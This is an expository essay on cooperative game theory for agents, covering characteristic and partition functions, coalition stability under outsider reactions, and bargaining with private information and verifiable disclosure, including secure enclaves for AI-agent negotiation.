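Axioms do not settle the choice between the two solutions. Hart (1985), in *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution*, derived Harsanyi's solution from axioms that look formally identical to the ones Aumann used for the λ-transfer value. The two sets differ only in the kind of object that counts as a solution. The weights are also hard to interpret. Some theorists read them as comparisons of utility that emerge from the game itself, but Scafuri and Yannelis (1984), in *Non-Symmetric Cardinal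 Value Allocations*, showed that the method can treat two agents very differently even if they have identical preferences and resources.

Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper*, argued that cooperative solutions in general run into such difficulties, and that the best remedy is to model the bargaining as a non-cooperative game. This seems right for the game with C and its two possible partners, since the disagreement is about how the negotiation would unfold. An analyst dividing gains among agents that cannot pay each other should therefore be more cautious than one using the Shapley value for agents that can.

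### When part of each payment is lost

Many real cases fall between freely transferable utility and no transfers at all. *The nonlinear Bernstein-Schrödinger equation in Economics* (Galichon, Kominers and Weber, 2015) outlines a model of matching with imperfectly transferable utility, which they published in full in 2019. The model includes transferable and non-transferable utility as special cases and also covers taxes on transfers, other losses and risk aversion.

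The agents in the table of fixed shares might now be able to pay each other, but through a platform that keeps 20% of every payment. To raise B from 40 to 45 and C from 10 to 15, A would have to send each of them 6.25. The result is (57.5, 45, 15), which adds up to 117.5 because the platform has taken 2.5. B and C no longer have a reason to leave, so the fee does not prevent the joint job. With a fee of 90%, A would have to send 100 to deliver the same total of 10, but it has only 70.

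The fee puts a kink in the frontier at the division with no payments. From there, either player must give up one credit for the other to gain 0.8. The total is highest at that division and falls as the payments grow, so the coalition has no single worth to enter in a characteristic function.

According to *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026), economists handle such cases by specifying which combinations of utility each pair can achieve, instead of looking for the matching with the largest total utility. They can still prove that an equilibrium exists and compute it if the possible partners are substitutes for one another. This approach is less restrictive than assuming transferable utility, but the analyst has to know which combinations each pair can achieve.

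Fees on individual payments also complicate transfers. Schlegel (2018), in *The Structure of Equilibria in Trading Networks with Frictions*, distinguishes players who care only about the sum of their transfers from players who care about each transfer separately. If C receives 10 from A and owes 10 to B, the two payments cancel out if C cares only about the sum. But if the platform keeps 20% of each payment, C receives only 8 and has to send 12.5 for B to get 10, so C loses 4.5. Players who face such fees have a reason to settle their debts jointly or to choose shorter chains of payment.

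Some solutions depend on free transfers even with only two players. One is the coco (cooperative-competitive) value, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed in 2013 for games with binding agreements and side payments. It splits a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player receives half the sum of their payoffs, and they choose the outcome that maximizes it. In the competitive part, which is zero-sum, the first player receives half the difference between their payoffs and the second loses the same amount. The value of the competitive part is the amount that the first player can guarantee itself and the second can prevent it from exceeding. Each player's coco value is the highest payoff in the cooperative part, plus this amount for the first player or minus it for the second.

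Suppose A and B exchange datasets that cost 25 each to prepare. A's is worth 75 to B, and B's is worth 35 to A. If both send real data, A gets 10 and B gets 50, so half the sum is 30, the highest possible. In the competitive part, each agent does best by sending filler, which makes the difference between their payoffs zero. The coco value is therefore 30 each, and B has to pay A 20 to reach it. If there is a 20% fee on the payment, B has to send about 22.2 to equalize the payoffs. A receives about 17.8 of that, and each agent ends up with about 27.8, so they can no longer reach the coco value.

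## What is a coalition worth when outsiders can react?

Even with a reliable enforcer and freely transferable payments, the analyst needs a number for v(S). In the three-agent game, A and B could earn 60 together no matter what C did. If C can compete with them, however, their earnings depend on how C responds to being left out. To find v(AB), the analyst must return to the underlying game of strategy and assume a response from C. Different assumptions give different characteristic functions for the same game.

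Suppose any two agents who leave the third can sell their work on either of two marketplaces. The third agent can flood one marketplace with cheap offers, which costs it 10 and earns it nothing. The pair earns 30 if it sells on the flooded marketplace and 90 otherwise. All three agents together still earn 120, and an agent working alone earns nothing.

### The alpha and beta forms

Let T be the set of players outside S, let σ_S and σ_T be the joint plans of the two groups, and let U_S be the total payoff of the members of S. In the alpha form, the worth of S is the most that it can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do:

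v_α(S) = max over σ_S of [min over σ_T of U_S(σ_S, σ_T)].

In the beta form, it is the most that the outsiders cannot stop S from getting:

v_β(S) = min over σ_T of [max over σ_S of U_S(σ_S, σ_T)].

The formulas differ in who chooses first. In the alpha form, S commits to a plan and the outsiders pick the most damaging reply. In the beta form, the outsiders commit and S replies, so v_β(S) is never lower than v_α(S). If A and B must choose their marketplace first, C floods it and they earn 30. If C must choose first, A and B use the other marketplace and earn 90.

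If both sides can choose at random, the two forms give the same value, v(AB) = 60. When A and B choose their marketplace by tossing a coin that C can't see, C finds the right marketplace half the time, and the pair earns 60 on average. When C tosses the coin, the pair also earns 60 on average, whichever marketplace the pair uses.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees this result for every finite game between two sides with opposite interests. It applies here because the calculation involves only the total payoff of S, which S tries to raise and the outsiders try to lower. If there are several outsiders, the two forms may differ again unless the outsiders can coordinate their random choices.

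When the members of S can't pay each other, there is no single total for S to maximize and the outsiders to minimize. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, therefore defined two kinds of effectiveness. A coalition is alpha-effective for a list of payoffs if it has one joint plan that gives every member at least the listed amount, whatever the outsiders do. It is beta-effective if, for each plan of the outsiders, it has a reply that gives every member at least that amount, even if no single plan works against all of them. Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, had already announced most of the results that the 1961 paper proved.

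Aumann gave a three-player game in which the two differ. In one version, A and B jointly choose red or blue, and C also chooses red or blue. If both sides choose red, A gains 1 and B loses 1. If both choose blue, A loses 1 and B gains 1. If the colours differ, A and B get nothing.

Suppose A and B know that C chooses red with probability q. They can choose red with probability 1 − q, which makes two reds as likely as two blues, so each gets 0 on average. The pair is therefore beta-effective for (0, 0). But the pair is not alpha-effective for (0, 0), because A and B would have to fix their own probability of red first. If that probability is above 0, C can choose red and B loses on average. If it is 0, C can choose blue and A loses. With side payments, the winner could compensate the loser, and the pair's worth would be 0 in both forms.

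### Would the outsiders really do their worst?

If every pair can count on only 60, the marketplace game has the same core as the original three-agent game. But C loses 10 by flooding a marketplace, so A and B may expect it to carry on as before, which would leave them with 90. If every pair expects this of its outsider, the core is empty, as in the earlier version where each pair earned 90. The two cases differ only in how the agents who might leave expect the outsider to react.

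If every pair thinks that the outsider will flood a marketplace with probability h, each pair expects 90 − 30h. The core is non-empty when this is at most 80, which requires h to be at least 1/3.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that outsiders would normally rather help themselves than harm S. They defended their procedure by arguing that the threat of losses puts pressure on an opponent, who may pay to avoid those losses. Ray finds this argument unconvincing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern apparently did too, since they went on to say that the real justification would be success in examples.

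Von Neumann and Morgenstern also argued that side payments make every game effectively constant-sum. If the players always pay each other to reach the largest possible total, their payoffs always add up to that amount, and one group can gain only at another's expense. Ray replies that we can't assume such payments once S acts on its own, because a payment between S and the outsiders would be part of an agreement between them. He suspects that the two had grown too fond of the characteristic function to give it up after spending more than 400 of their book's 740 pages on zero-sum games, where it makes more sense.

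An analyst cannot defend the alpha form as cautious, because a low estimate of what a coalition can get makes a proposal that the coalition dislikes more likely to count as stable. For example, an analyst who enters 60 for each pair when the agents expect 90 will predict a stable agreement among all three, even though two of them are preparing to leave.

Hostility is more plausible if the outsider can commit to it. Flooding a marketplace costs C 10, so there is little reason to expect C to do it without a commitment. But suppose C makes a deposit of 20 that it forfeits if A and B leave and it doesn't flood the marketplace. Holding back would then cost C 20, so A and B should expect only 60. If all three agents make such deposits, they can divide the 120 equally and nobody has to carry out a threat. An analyst who knows about the deposits should include them as moves in the game.

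Repetition might provide another reason. Aumann showed that the payoffs in the beta-core, the core based on beta-effectiveness, are exactly the payoffs of strong equilibria when the same game is repeated endlessly and players care about their long-run averages. If A and B break an agreement, C can punish them in later rounds, but they can observe this and adapt. The worth of their coalition therefore depends on what C can prevent them from getting, as in the beta form. But a strong equilibrium need not be subgame-perfect, so this result still allows C to threaten a punishment that it wouldn't want to carry out.

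In some games, a coalition S is worth the same whether outsiders try to hurt it or pursue their own interests. In a constant-sum game, outsiders do best for themselves by doing the worst to S. If A and B are traders who exchange goods they already own, the worst C can do is refuse to trade with them, which it does anyway once they have left. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the term "c-games" for games that a characteristic function represents adequately. Ray adds voting, bargaining and public goods that benefit only one locality as further examples. AI agents that pool their own resources for a private task may be playing a c-game, but agents that compete for the same customers generally aren't.

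### Partition functions

When outsiders matter, the analyst can let a coalition's worth depend on how everyone else is grouped. A partition P divides all the players into separate coalitions, and a partition function v(S; P) gives the worth of each coalition S in each partition that contains it. Ray lists 1963 work by Robert Thrall and William Lucas among the early attempts to extend characteristic functions in this way. With three players, the characteristic function has seven entries and the partition function has ten. With ten players, the counts are 1,023 and 562,595.

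To calculate these entries, Ray treats each coalition in P as a single player and looks for a Nash equilibrium between the coalitions. Members of a coalition have binding agreements with each other, but there are no agreements between coalitions. In the marketplace game, C's best choice is not to flood, so v(AB; {AB, C}) = 90 and v(C; {AB, C}) = 0. This method gives one number for each entry only if each coalition's total payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so Ray concentrates on games where this is true.

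A partition function tells A what it would earn in each grouping, but not which grouping would follow if it left the grand coalition. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, developed several tests of whether a grouping is stable, starting from how each player values its position in the whole grouping. Two assumptions associated with their work are now standard. Under the gamma rule, a coalition that loses a member falls apart and the remaining members act alone. Under the delta rule, they stay together. (Some economists use "delta" for a different assumption, that the outsiders keep to the strategies they would have used if no coalition had formed.)

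Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, defined a core by assuming that each outsider acts alone. In their model, each country pollutes by producing goods and suffers from the total pollution. When a coalition S forms, its members choose their emissions together, accounting for the damage they do to one another. Every other country chooses its own emissions and considers only the damage to itself. The worth of S is its total payoff in the resulting Nash equilibrium.

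Chander and Tulkens proved that the core based on these worths, the gamma-core, is never empty in their model, and they gave a formula for payments between countries that reach it. The alpha form would be much less useful here, because it assumes that outsiders pollute as much as they can just to harm S. Chander and Tulkens also reject the assumption that outsiders leave their strategies unchanged, since a country's best level of emissions may change when others form a coalition.

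### A cartel

Ray uses a cartel to show how much these assumptions matter. Suppose agents A, B and C sell the same service, which costs them 6 per unit to provide, and the price is 30 minus the total number of units sold. Agents in the same cartel choose their output together and share the profit, while separate cartels compete.

If all three join, they sell 12 units at a price of 18 and earn 12 × 12 = 144. If A leaves and the other two stay together, A and the pair each sell 8 units at a price of 14 and each earn 64. If all three compete, each sells 6 units at a price of 12 and earns 36.

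| Grouping | Profit of each cartel | Profit per agent, if shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 144 | 48 |
| A alone, B and C together | 64 and 64 | 64 for A, 32 each for B and C |
| All separate | 36, 36 and 36 | 36 |

In the alpha form, any coalition smaller than the full cartel is worth nothing, because outsiders could offer 24 units and push the price down to cost. The core therefore contains every division of the 144 that gives nobody less than zero, even one that gives everything to A. Chander and Tulkens report that the economist Karl-Göran Mäler found the same problem in a model of acid rain. He put no limit on how much outsiders could pollute, found that every efficient outcome was in the core and concluded that the concept was useless.

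Under the gamma rule, an agent that leaves expects 36, so the core consists of the divisions that give everyone at least 36. Pairs don't narrow the core, because any two agents together get at least 72 in such a division and would earn only 64 together if they left. Under the delta rule, an agent that leaves expects 64. The three agents would need 192 in total to stay, but the cartel has only 144, so the core is empty.

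We can choose between the two rules by working out what B and C would do after A has left for good. Together they earn 64, so at least one of them gets no more than 32 and could earn 36 by leaving too. The pair therefore breaks up, and A also ends up with 36. Ray concludes that A should foresee this and stay. The gamma rule gives the right prediction in this game.

### When the others stay together

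Ray's other example is a public good that benefits all three agents, whoever contributes to it. Each unit of effort adds 1 to every agent's payoff, but contributing r units also subtracts r³/3 from the contributor's own payoff. An agent acting alone contributes 1 unit, because any further effort would lower its own payoff. In a coalition of s agents, each member also counts the benefit to the other members and contributes √s units.

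If all three act together, each contributes about 1.73 units and gets 3.46. If A leaves and B and C stay together, B and C reduce their contributions to about 1.41 each, while A contributes 1. A then gets 3.50, and B and C get 2.89 each. If all three act alone, each gets 2.67.

A therefore gains by leaving as long as B and C stay together, which they will, because they get 2.89 each by staying together and 2.67 each by splitting up. Offering A a larger share of the joint payoff doesn't help, because the three agents' average is only 3.46, so at least one of them will always get less than the 3.50 it could get by leaving alone. The delta rule gives the right prediction here, and the full coalition breaks up even though its total payoff is the highest.

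This example raises a difficulty for the gamma-core of pollution games, because cutting emissions is also a public good. Chander and Tulkens acknowledge that their rule makes a deviating coalition somewhat pessimistic, since it would generally do better if the outsiders formed coalitions of their own. In Ray's example, A stays if it has the pessimistic expectation of getting 2.67 after leaving, but leaves if it expects 3.50.

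*The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander 2003) later defended the gamma-core with a model in which coalitions can freely merge or break apart and care only about the final outcome. That could matter in the public-good game because, as Ray notes, if A can return, B and C might deliberately split up to bring A back on more equal terms. The gamma rule is therefore easier to defend when leaving is reversible than when it is final.

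An analyst could also derive the outsiders' reaction instead of choosing a rule. Ray and Vohra (1999) do this in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* by defining a bargaining game on the partition function.

### When a coalition harms outsiders

In both of Ray's examples, outsiders benefit when other agents form a coalition, which is a positive externality. In the cartel, A earns 64 when B and C restrict output together, but only 36 when they compete. With a negative externality, a coalition makes outsiders worse off, and the gamma rule, rather than the delta rule, can then give the higher worth.

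*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of compromise between agents with different values, gives an example with agents A, B and C. A and B can each pursue their own project, a project they share, or a broader project that helps everyone. C benefits from their individual projects but not from the one A and B share.

| What A and B pursue | A gets | B gets | C gets |
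|---|---|---|---|
| Their own projects | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Their shared project | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| The broader project | 6 | 6 | 17 |

The broader project is better for everyone than the individual projects. But A and B can get 8 each by working together. If C expects A and B to return to their individual projects when it refuses a deal, C won't accept less than 15. No outcome gives 8 each to A and B and 15 to C, so the core is empty.

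Side payments wouldn't solve this problem. The three agents can reach at most 29 in total, from the broader project, but A and B want 16 between them and C wants 15, which adds up to 31. The demands exceed the total because A and B expect to work as a pair if talks break down, while C expects them to work separately.

If C instead assumes that A and B will stay together, as the delta rule implies, it expects only 5 without a deal. C can then pay A and B 2 each to choose the broader project, so the three end up with (8, 8, 13). No agent or pair can do better by leaving. Without payments, A and B would keep to their shared project, and the total would be 21 instead of 29.

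The gamma rule is thus pessimistic for a deviator when coalitions benefit outsiders, and optimistic when coalitions harm outsiders. More pessimistic expectations make leaving less attractive, so they can only add divisions to the core. Using the gamma rule for both kinds of game therefore tends to overstate the stability of large coalitions when they benefit outsiders and understate it when they harm outsiders.

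Treutlein proposes a test that doesn't require choosing between the rules. A deviating coalition assumes the worst about how the outsiders will group themselves, but also that each group will choose something efficient for its own members. C must then allow for A and B pursuing their shared project, but not for pure sabotage. Treutlein proves that the resulting core is never empty if every player's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player.

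This is more reasonable than expecting outsiders to do as much harm as they can, but it can still make an agreement look more secure than it is. In Ray's public-good game, A would have to allow for B and C splitting up and would expect 2.67, so A would stay. If A knows that its departure is final and that B and C do better together, it will leave.

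## What can a coalition agree on when its members hold private information?

So far, A and B have known what their joint work would earn and what it would cost each of them. Suppose instead that only A knows its own costs and only B knows how much it would pay. Even a perfect enforcer cannot carry out a contract to trade whenever both sides gain, because it can't tell when both would gain. A contract can depend only on what the enforcer can verify and what the members choose to reveal. An agreement is incentive compatible if each member does best by reporting its private information truthfully, provided the others do the same.

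### A sale with hidden costs and values

Suppose A can sell B a dataset. Supplying it costs A nothing if A already has the data, and 80 if A has to collect it. The dataset is worth 20 to B if B already has something similar, and 100 if it doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and each agent knows only its own cost or value. The table shows what the two can gain together.

| | Worth 20 to B | Worth 100 to B |
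|---|---|---|
| **Costs A 0** | 20 | 100 |
| **Costs A 80** | No worthwhile sale | 20 |

If they trade whenever there is a gain, they earn (20 + 100 + 20 + 0) / 4 = 35 on average. They might try a contract in which both report their figures and the price depends on the reports. The price is 20 if the cost is 0 and the value is 20, 50 if they are 0 and 100, and 80 if they are 80 and 100. Neither side makes a loss by reporting honestly. But if A's cost is 0, it earns 20 or 50 by reporting honestly, an average of 35. If it claims a cost of 80 instead, it sells half the time at a price of 80, an average of 40. So A lies when its cost is 0, and the sale then falls through whenever B's value is 20.

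Changing the prices doesn't help. When A's cost is 80, it sells half the time and will refuse to take part unless it expects at least to break even. If A's cost is 0 and it claims 80, it receives the same payments as a seller with a cost of 80 but saves 80 whenever it sells, which is worth 40 on average. A must therefore expect at least 40 from reporting honestly when its cost is 0, and so at least 20 on average over its two possible costs. The same argument applies to B, because a buyer with a value of 100 can imitate one with a value of 20. Together A and B need at least 40 on average, but efficient trade produces only 35, so no voluntary agreement can achieve efficient trade unless an outsider contributes an average of 5.

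A cleverer negotiation wouldn't help either. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, use the revelation principle to explain why. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a coordinator could ask both traders for their figures in private, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither trader could gain by lying to the coordinator, because it could then also have gained by bargaining differently in the original game, which an equilibrium rules out. We can therefore find out what bargaining can achieve by studying only agreements with honest reports.

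Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that efficient trade is impossible when the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, each can fall anywhere in some interval, the two intervals overlap, and both traders have utility linear in money. The theorem does not cover cases with only two possible costs and two possible values, and some of these allow efficient trade. For example, if the cost is 1 or 4 and the value is 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. No fixed price works for A and B, because it would have to be at most 20 and at least 80.

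If the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, efficient trade would yield an average gain of 16.7 but require a subsidy of the same size. The best agreement without a subsidy allows a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, and it yields about 14.1. The traders can reach this result by each naming a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trading at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, a seller with a cost of 30 asks for 45 and a buyer with a value of 50 offers about 41.7, so they don't trade even though a sale would yield a gain of 20.

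The result depends on the assumption that utility is linear in money. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead assumed that the good is normal, meaning roughly that a richer buyer would pay more for it. They found that efficient trade is possible if the traders' utility functions don't respond too strongly to their private information. Linear utility, which makes v(S) a single number, can therefore also make efficient trade harder.

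### What A and B can still achieve

A and B can keep the prices of 20, 50 and 80 and remove the reason to lie by cancelling some sales. If each of the two sales with a gain of 20 goes ahead with probability 5/6, A earns 33.3 on average when its cost is 0, whether or not it reports honestly, and so does B when its value is 100. The average total gain is then (100 + 5/6 × 20 + 5/6 × 20) / 4 = 33.3, the most any voluntary agreement without a subsidy can produce here.

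This agreement needs stricter enforcement than usual. Suppose the reports are 80 and 100 and the lottery cancels the sale. Both agents now know that they could gain 20 by trading anyway, so they will want to ignore the lottery. If they expect to ignore it, A has a reason to lie again. The agreement is incentive compatible only if they cannot cancel it together.

A fixed price avoids the lottery. At a price of 20, A sells whenever its cost is 0, and the average gain is 30. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a fixed price can preserve at least half of the possible gains despite private information if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

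When the parties sign matters more than the details of the price. An agreement is ex ante if they sign it before they learn their private information, and interim if they sign it afterwards. Suppose the two principals sign when they deploy their agents, before either knows the figures for any dataset. They can then use the prices of 20, 50 and 80 with no lottery, and add two side payments. A pays B 5 whenever A reports a cost of 80, and B pays A 5 whenever B reports a value of 20. When A's cost is 0, lying now earns A no more than honesty. Each side expects 17.5, so together they expect the full 35.

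But when A's cost turns out to be 80, A makes nothing on the sale, pays 5, and receives 5 half the time, so it expects to lose 2.5 and would refuse to sign at that point. Myerson and Satterthwaite note the same weakness in a general method by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. The method makes efficient trade incentive compatible without a subsidy, but an agent that already knows its preferences may expect a loss. A framework contract signed in advance can therefore achieve more than separate deals, as long as agents cannot opt out once they know the facts of a job.

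The distinction also affects whether the characteristic function exists. Forges and Serrano (2011) explain in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* that at the ex ante stage each coalition has a well-defined set of expected payoffs, with or without incentive constraints. In the example, v(AB) is 35. At the interim stage, what a coalition can do depends on how much its members tell each other, so a theorist has to specify that before working out which agreements are stable.

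### Who can object, and on what grounds?

Robert Wilson proposed two answers in 1978. The coarse core assumes that members of a coalition share no information. They can reject an agreement only if an alternative is better for every member in every case that is possible given their common knowledge, meaning what they all know, all know that they all know, and so on. The fine core lets them share any information they like and object on the basis of what they learn together, so it contains fewer agreements.

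Wilson assumed that everyone could verify the facts by the time the enforcer acted, so he didn't have to account for lying. Without verification, both the agreement and the alternatives to it must be incentive compatible, so that no member gains by lying. The incentive-compatible coarse core and fine core add this requirement to Wilson's coarse core and fine core.

Dutta and Vohra (2003) argue in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core* that the coarse core allows too little communication and the fine core too much. In one of their examples, restated in the terms used here, A can sell a dataset to B or C, but not both, at no cost to itself. The dataset is worth 10 or 5 to B and 6 or 1 to C, with all four combinations equally likely. The three agents consider an agreement with the following payoffs.

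| | Worth 6 to C | Worth 1 to C |
|---|---|---|
| **Worth 10 to B** | A 5, B 4, C 1 | A 5, B 5, C 0 |
| **Worth 5 to B** | A 6, B 0, C 0 | A 5, B 0, C 0 |

C buys the data in the lower left case and B buys it in the others. In the upper left case, B's payment of 6 includes 1 for C, which gets nothing else from the agreement. Neither buyer gains by lying about its value.

A and B cannot cut C out in a way that is better for A on average and for B at both of its values. Under the agreement, they get an average of 7.5 together over all four cases, which is the most they could make as a pair. The agreement is therefore in the coarse core.

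Now suppose B's value is 10 and it offers A 5.1 for the data, whatever C's value is. B would get 4.9 from this deal, more than the 4.5 it expects from the agreement. Without further information, A would refuse, because it expects 5.25 from the agreement. But a buyer with a value of 5 would never pay 5.1, so A can infer from the offer that B's value is 10. In that case the agreement gives A only 5, so A should accept.

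Changing one entry removes this possibility. Suppose the agreement gives A 4 and B 6 when B's value is 10 and C's is 1. When B's value is 10, B now expects 5 and A expects 4.5, so both could gain from a price between 4.5 and 5. But B would also accept such a price if its value were 5. A can't tell which value B has, and the agreement gives A an average of 5 over all four cases, so A should refuse.

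Dutta and Vohra's credible core rules out the first agreement but keeps the second. Under it, a coalition can object based on a claim only if members for whom the claim is false would gain nothing by joining. The coarse core keeps both agreements. The fine core rejects both because it lets A take B's word for its value. An offer can also be credible because only an honest agent could carry it out. In another of Dutta and Vohra's examples, an agent offers half a unit of a good, which it owns only if its claim is true.

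Forges and Serrano describe later work by Serrano and Vohra that generalizes the idea. A mediator invites agents to join an alternative, and each accepts or refuses in private. The agents who accept in equilibrium determine what the alternative reveals. Simple alternatives for a single coalition give the credible core, and more elaborate lotteries give other cores. The theory assumes that nobody learns anything from a failed attempt. That is hard to accept in the example, because if A turned down 5.1 for some other reason, it would still know that B's value was 10.

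### When every agreement has an objection

The incentive-compatible fine core is empty for the original sale between A and B. Every honest, voluntary agreement cancels some worthwhile sales, and in those cases the two can share their figures and trade under the fine core. The coarse core is not empty, because Dutta and Vohra report that it never is in a well-behaved economy with only two agents.

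*Incomplete Information, Incentive Compatibility and the Core* (Vohra, 1997), a working paper for an article published in 1999, showed that the incentive-compatible coarse core may be empty when there are three agents. Forges and Serrano call this a real challenge to core theory, because the coarse core is the most permissive of these concepts. If it is empty, the concepts that allow members to share information are empty too.

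Transferable utility makes agreement easier but does not guarantee it. *Incentives and the core of an exchange economy*, by Forges, Minelli and Vohra, surveys results for agreements made before agents learn their private information (ex ante) and after. For ex ante agreements, Forges, Mertens and Vohra (2002), in *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects*, found that the core is non-empty in almost all economies where utility is linear in money, because payments can reward honesty. They also found a well-behaved economy where it is empty. *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in Exchange Economies* (2006) uses d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's method to rule out such exceptions when each agent's value depends only on its own information and the agents' information is independent.

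Interim agreements need stronger conditions. Dutta and Vohra show that the credible core is non-empty when a single seller with a known cost faces several buyers who know their own values. In that setting, a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, gives a stable result. The credible core is also non-empty when utility is linear in money, the core would be non-empty if all information were public, and any agent's information can be worked out from what the others know. The last condition means that the others can always catch a lone liar. Agents that work from shared records may meet it for facts about the job, but are unlikely to meet it for their principals' plans.

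### Virtual utility

Private information also changes how a coalition should compare payoffs. *Cooperative games with incomplete information* (Myerson 2005, first published in 1984) extended the Nash bargaining solution and the λ-transfer value to games with private information by replacing each player's utility with a virtual utility. A player's type is everything that the player privately knows, and virtual utility exaggerates the difference between the true type and the false types that might imitate it.

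In the sale example, a seller with a cost of 0 is tempted to claim 80, so each sale at a reported cost of 80 raises the reward needed to keep that seller honest. In the best voluntary agreement, this adds 20 to the cost of 80, giving a virtual cost of 100. Similarly, B's value of 20 becomes a virtual value of 0. The two sales with a real gain of 20 therefore have a virtual gain of 0, which is why a lottery can decide whether they go ahead. The sale with a real gain of 100 involves neither adjusted figure, so its virtual gain is also 100 and it always happens. This matches Myerson's general result that players in an incentive-efficient agreement maximize their total virtual utility.

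Myerson (2007) used the same idea to define a core in *Virtual utility and the core for games with incomplete information*, and proved that this core is non-empty in games with side payments, independent types and a balanced structure. The coalition may need to offer severance payments to stop its members from leaving.

Virtual utility has a drawback as a rule for dividing gains. In *Values for cooperative games with incomplete information*, de Clippel (2002) constructed a game in which one of three players contributes only by relaxing the incentive constraints on the other two. Myerson's value gives that player nothing, while averaging over orders of arrival, as the Shapley value does, gives it a positive amount. A positive amount seems better, because if C could certify A's costs, A and B could earn more with C than without it, and C would have good reason to expect a share.

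### If agents can prove facts about themselves

All the impossibility results above assume that agents can make claims but not prove them. Software agents might be able to prove theirs, for example by opening their records to inspection. If A could prove its cost, it could not claim 80 when the cost was 0. A duty to disclose might not even be necessary, because a seller with a cost of 80 would want to prove it, and B would therefore take silence to mean a cost of 0, which economists call unraveling.

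An agent can be worse off because it is able to prove its private information. Suppose only one seller in ten has a cost of 0, and B, with a value of 100, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If costs can't be proved, B offers 80, which every seller accepts, and gains 20. Offering 0 would gain it only 10 on average. A seller with a cost of 0 therefore makes 80. If costs can be proved and B assumes that any seller who gives no proof has a cost of 0, the seller with a cost of 0 is offered 0. The sale takes place either way, so the only effect is to move 80 from that seller to B. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a general class of games, in which some equilibria leave the informed party worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

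Agents may also refuse to prove one fact because the proof would reveal another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries bargaining over territory. Country 2 may be strong or weak, and if country 1 thinks weakness is likely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 rejects, which leads to war. A strong country 2 could let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also reveal which of two locations is its weak point. Country 1 would launch a sneak attack if it knew the location, but it would not guess, because it would lose more from hitting the wrong location than it would gain from hitting the right one. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries go to war.

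DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices before it reveals anything or acts. If all the devices are the expected ones, they disclose their owners' information to each other and carry out an agreed plan. If one player submits something else, the other devices withhold all information from that player and punish it as severely as they can. Country 2 would open its bases only if country 1 had already committed to a fair division and to not attacking.

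With such devices, the players can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against that punishment. Forges had shown in 2013 that the payoffs must also be incentive compatible if the devices can commit to actions but not disclose information. Devices that can do both remove that requirement, so A and B could use the prices of 20, 50 and 80 and earn the full 35, with a refusal to trade as the punishment.

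The theorem assumes that players can stay silent but cannot lie. It also assumes that each player knows which device the others are running, a problem discussed in the section on programs reading each other's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that showing one's code might reveal the information it is supposed to protect. They suggest that agents could send copies of themselves into a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything another agent's device refused to disclose.

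### Inspection without possession

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a secure box of this kind for the sale of an invention. An investor won't pay for an invention before seeing it, and has no need to pay afterwards. The inventor anticipates this and shows nothing. A non-disclosure agreement lets the inventor sue, but only if the inventor can find out and prove that the investor used the idea.

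In their proposal, both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price. If both accept, the environment releases the invention and the payment together. If either refuses, the environment deletes everything, so the investor never sees the invention.

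Suppose the invention is worth 100 if the investor backs it and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. Without the secure environment, the inventor would keep its 40 and the investor would get nothing.

The hardware is an enforcer that might itself cheat, so the condition from the section on binding agreements returns in a new form. Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several hardware providers so that it takes k of them to reconstruct it. If p is the chance of detecting each provider's breach and C is the penalty for each one when they are caught, their threshold for a safe secret is

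Φ = k × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ × C.

With p = 0.2 and C = 100, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to 25. If three have to collude, the limit rises to about 286, because they must share the proceeds and all three must escape detection. The inventor of something more valuable can reveal just part of it.

The agents may also misjudge the price. Stephenson and colleagues limit the damage by giving the investor's agent a maximum budget and letting the inventor's agent reject a low offer. An agent also has to know what protection it has. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) places language models in this setting and uses the prompt to tell the inventor's agent how the environment works and that it prevents leaks.

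Only the inventor has private information in this model. The investor's agent can examine the invention, but the inventor's agent cannot examine how much the investor would pay. Secure hardware can show which instructions an agent received, but a principal who values a dataset at 100 can tell its agent that the dataset is worth 20. The agent could then pass a full inspection of its code and memory, because it would be honestly reporting what its principal had told it.

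How much this matters depends on what the other side can prove. If A can document its cost but B's value remains hidden, a contract can set the price at 20 when the cost is 0 and at 80 when the cost is 80. Every worthwhile sale then goes ahead and the pair earns 35, although any contract that achieves this must give B at least 20 of the 35 on average. But A's cost may be as hard to document as B's value, for instance if it consists mainly of other work that A's principal would have to give up. Neither side can then prove its figure, and the most they can earn from a voluntary agreement is again 33.3.

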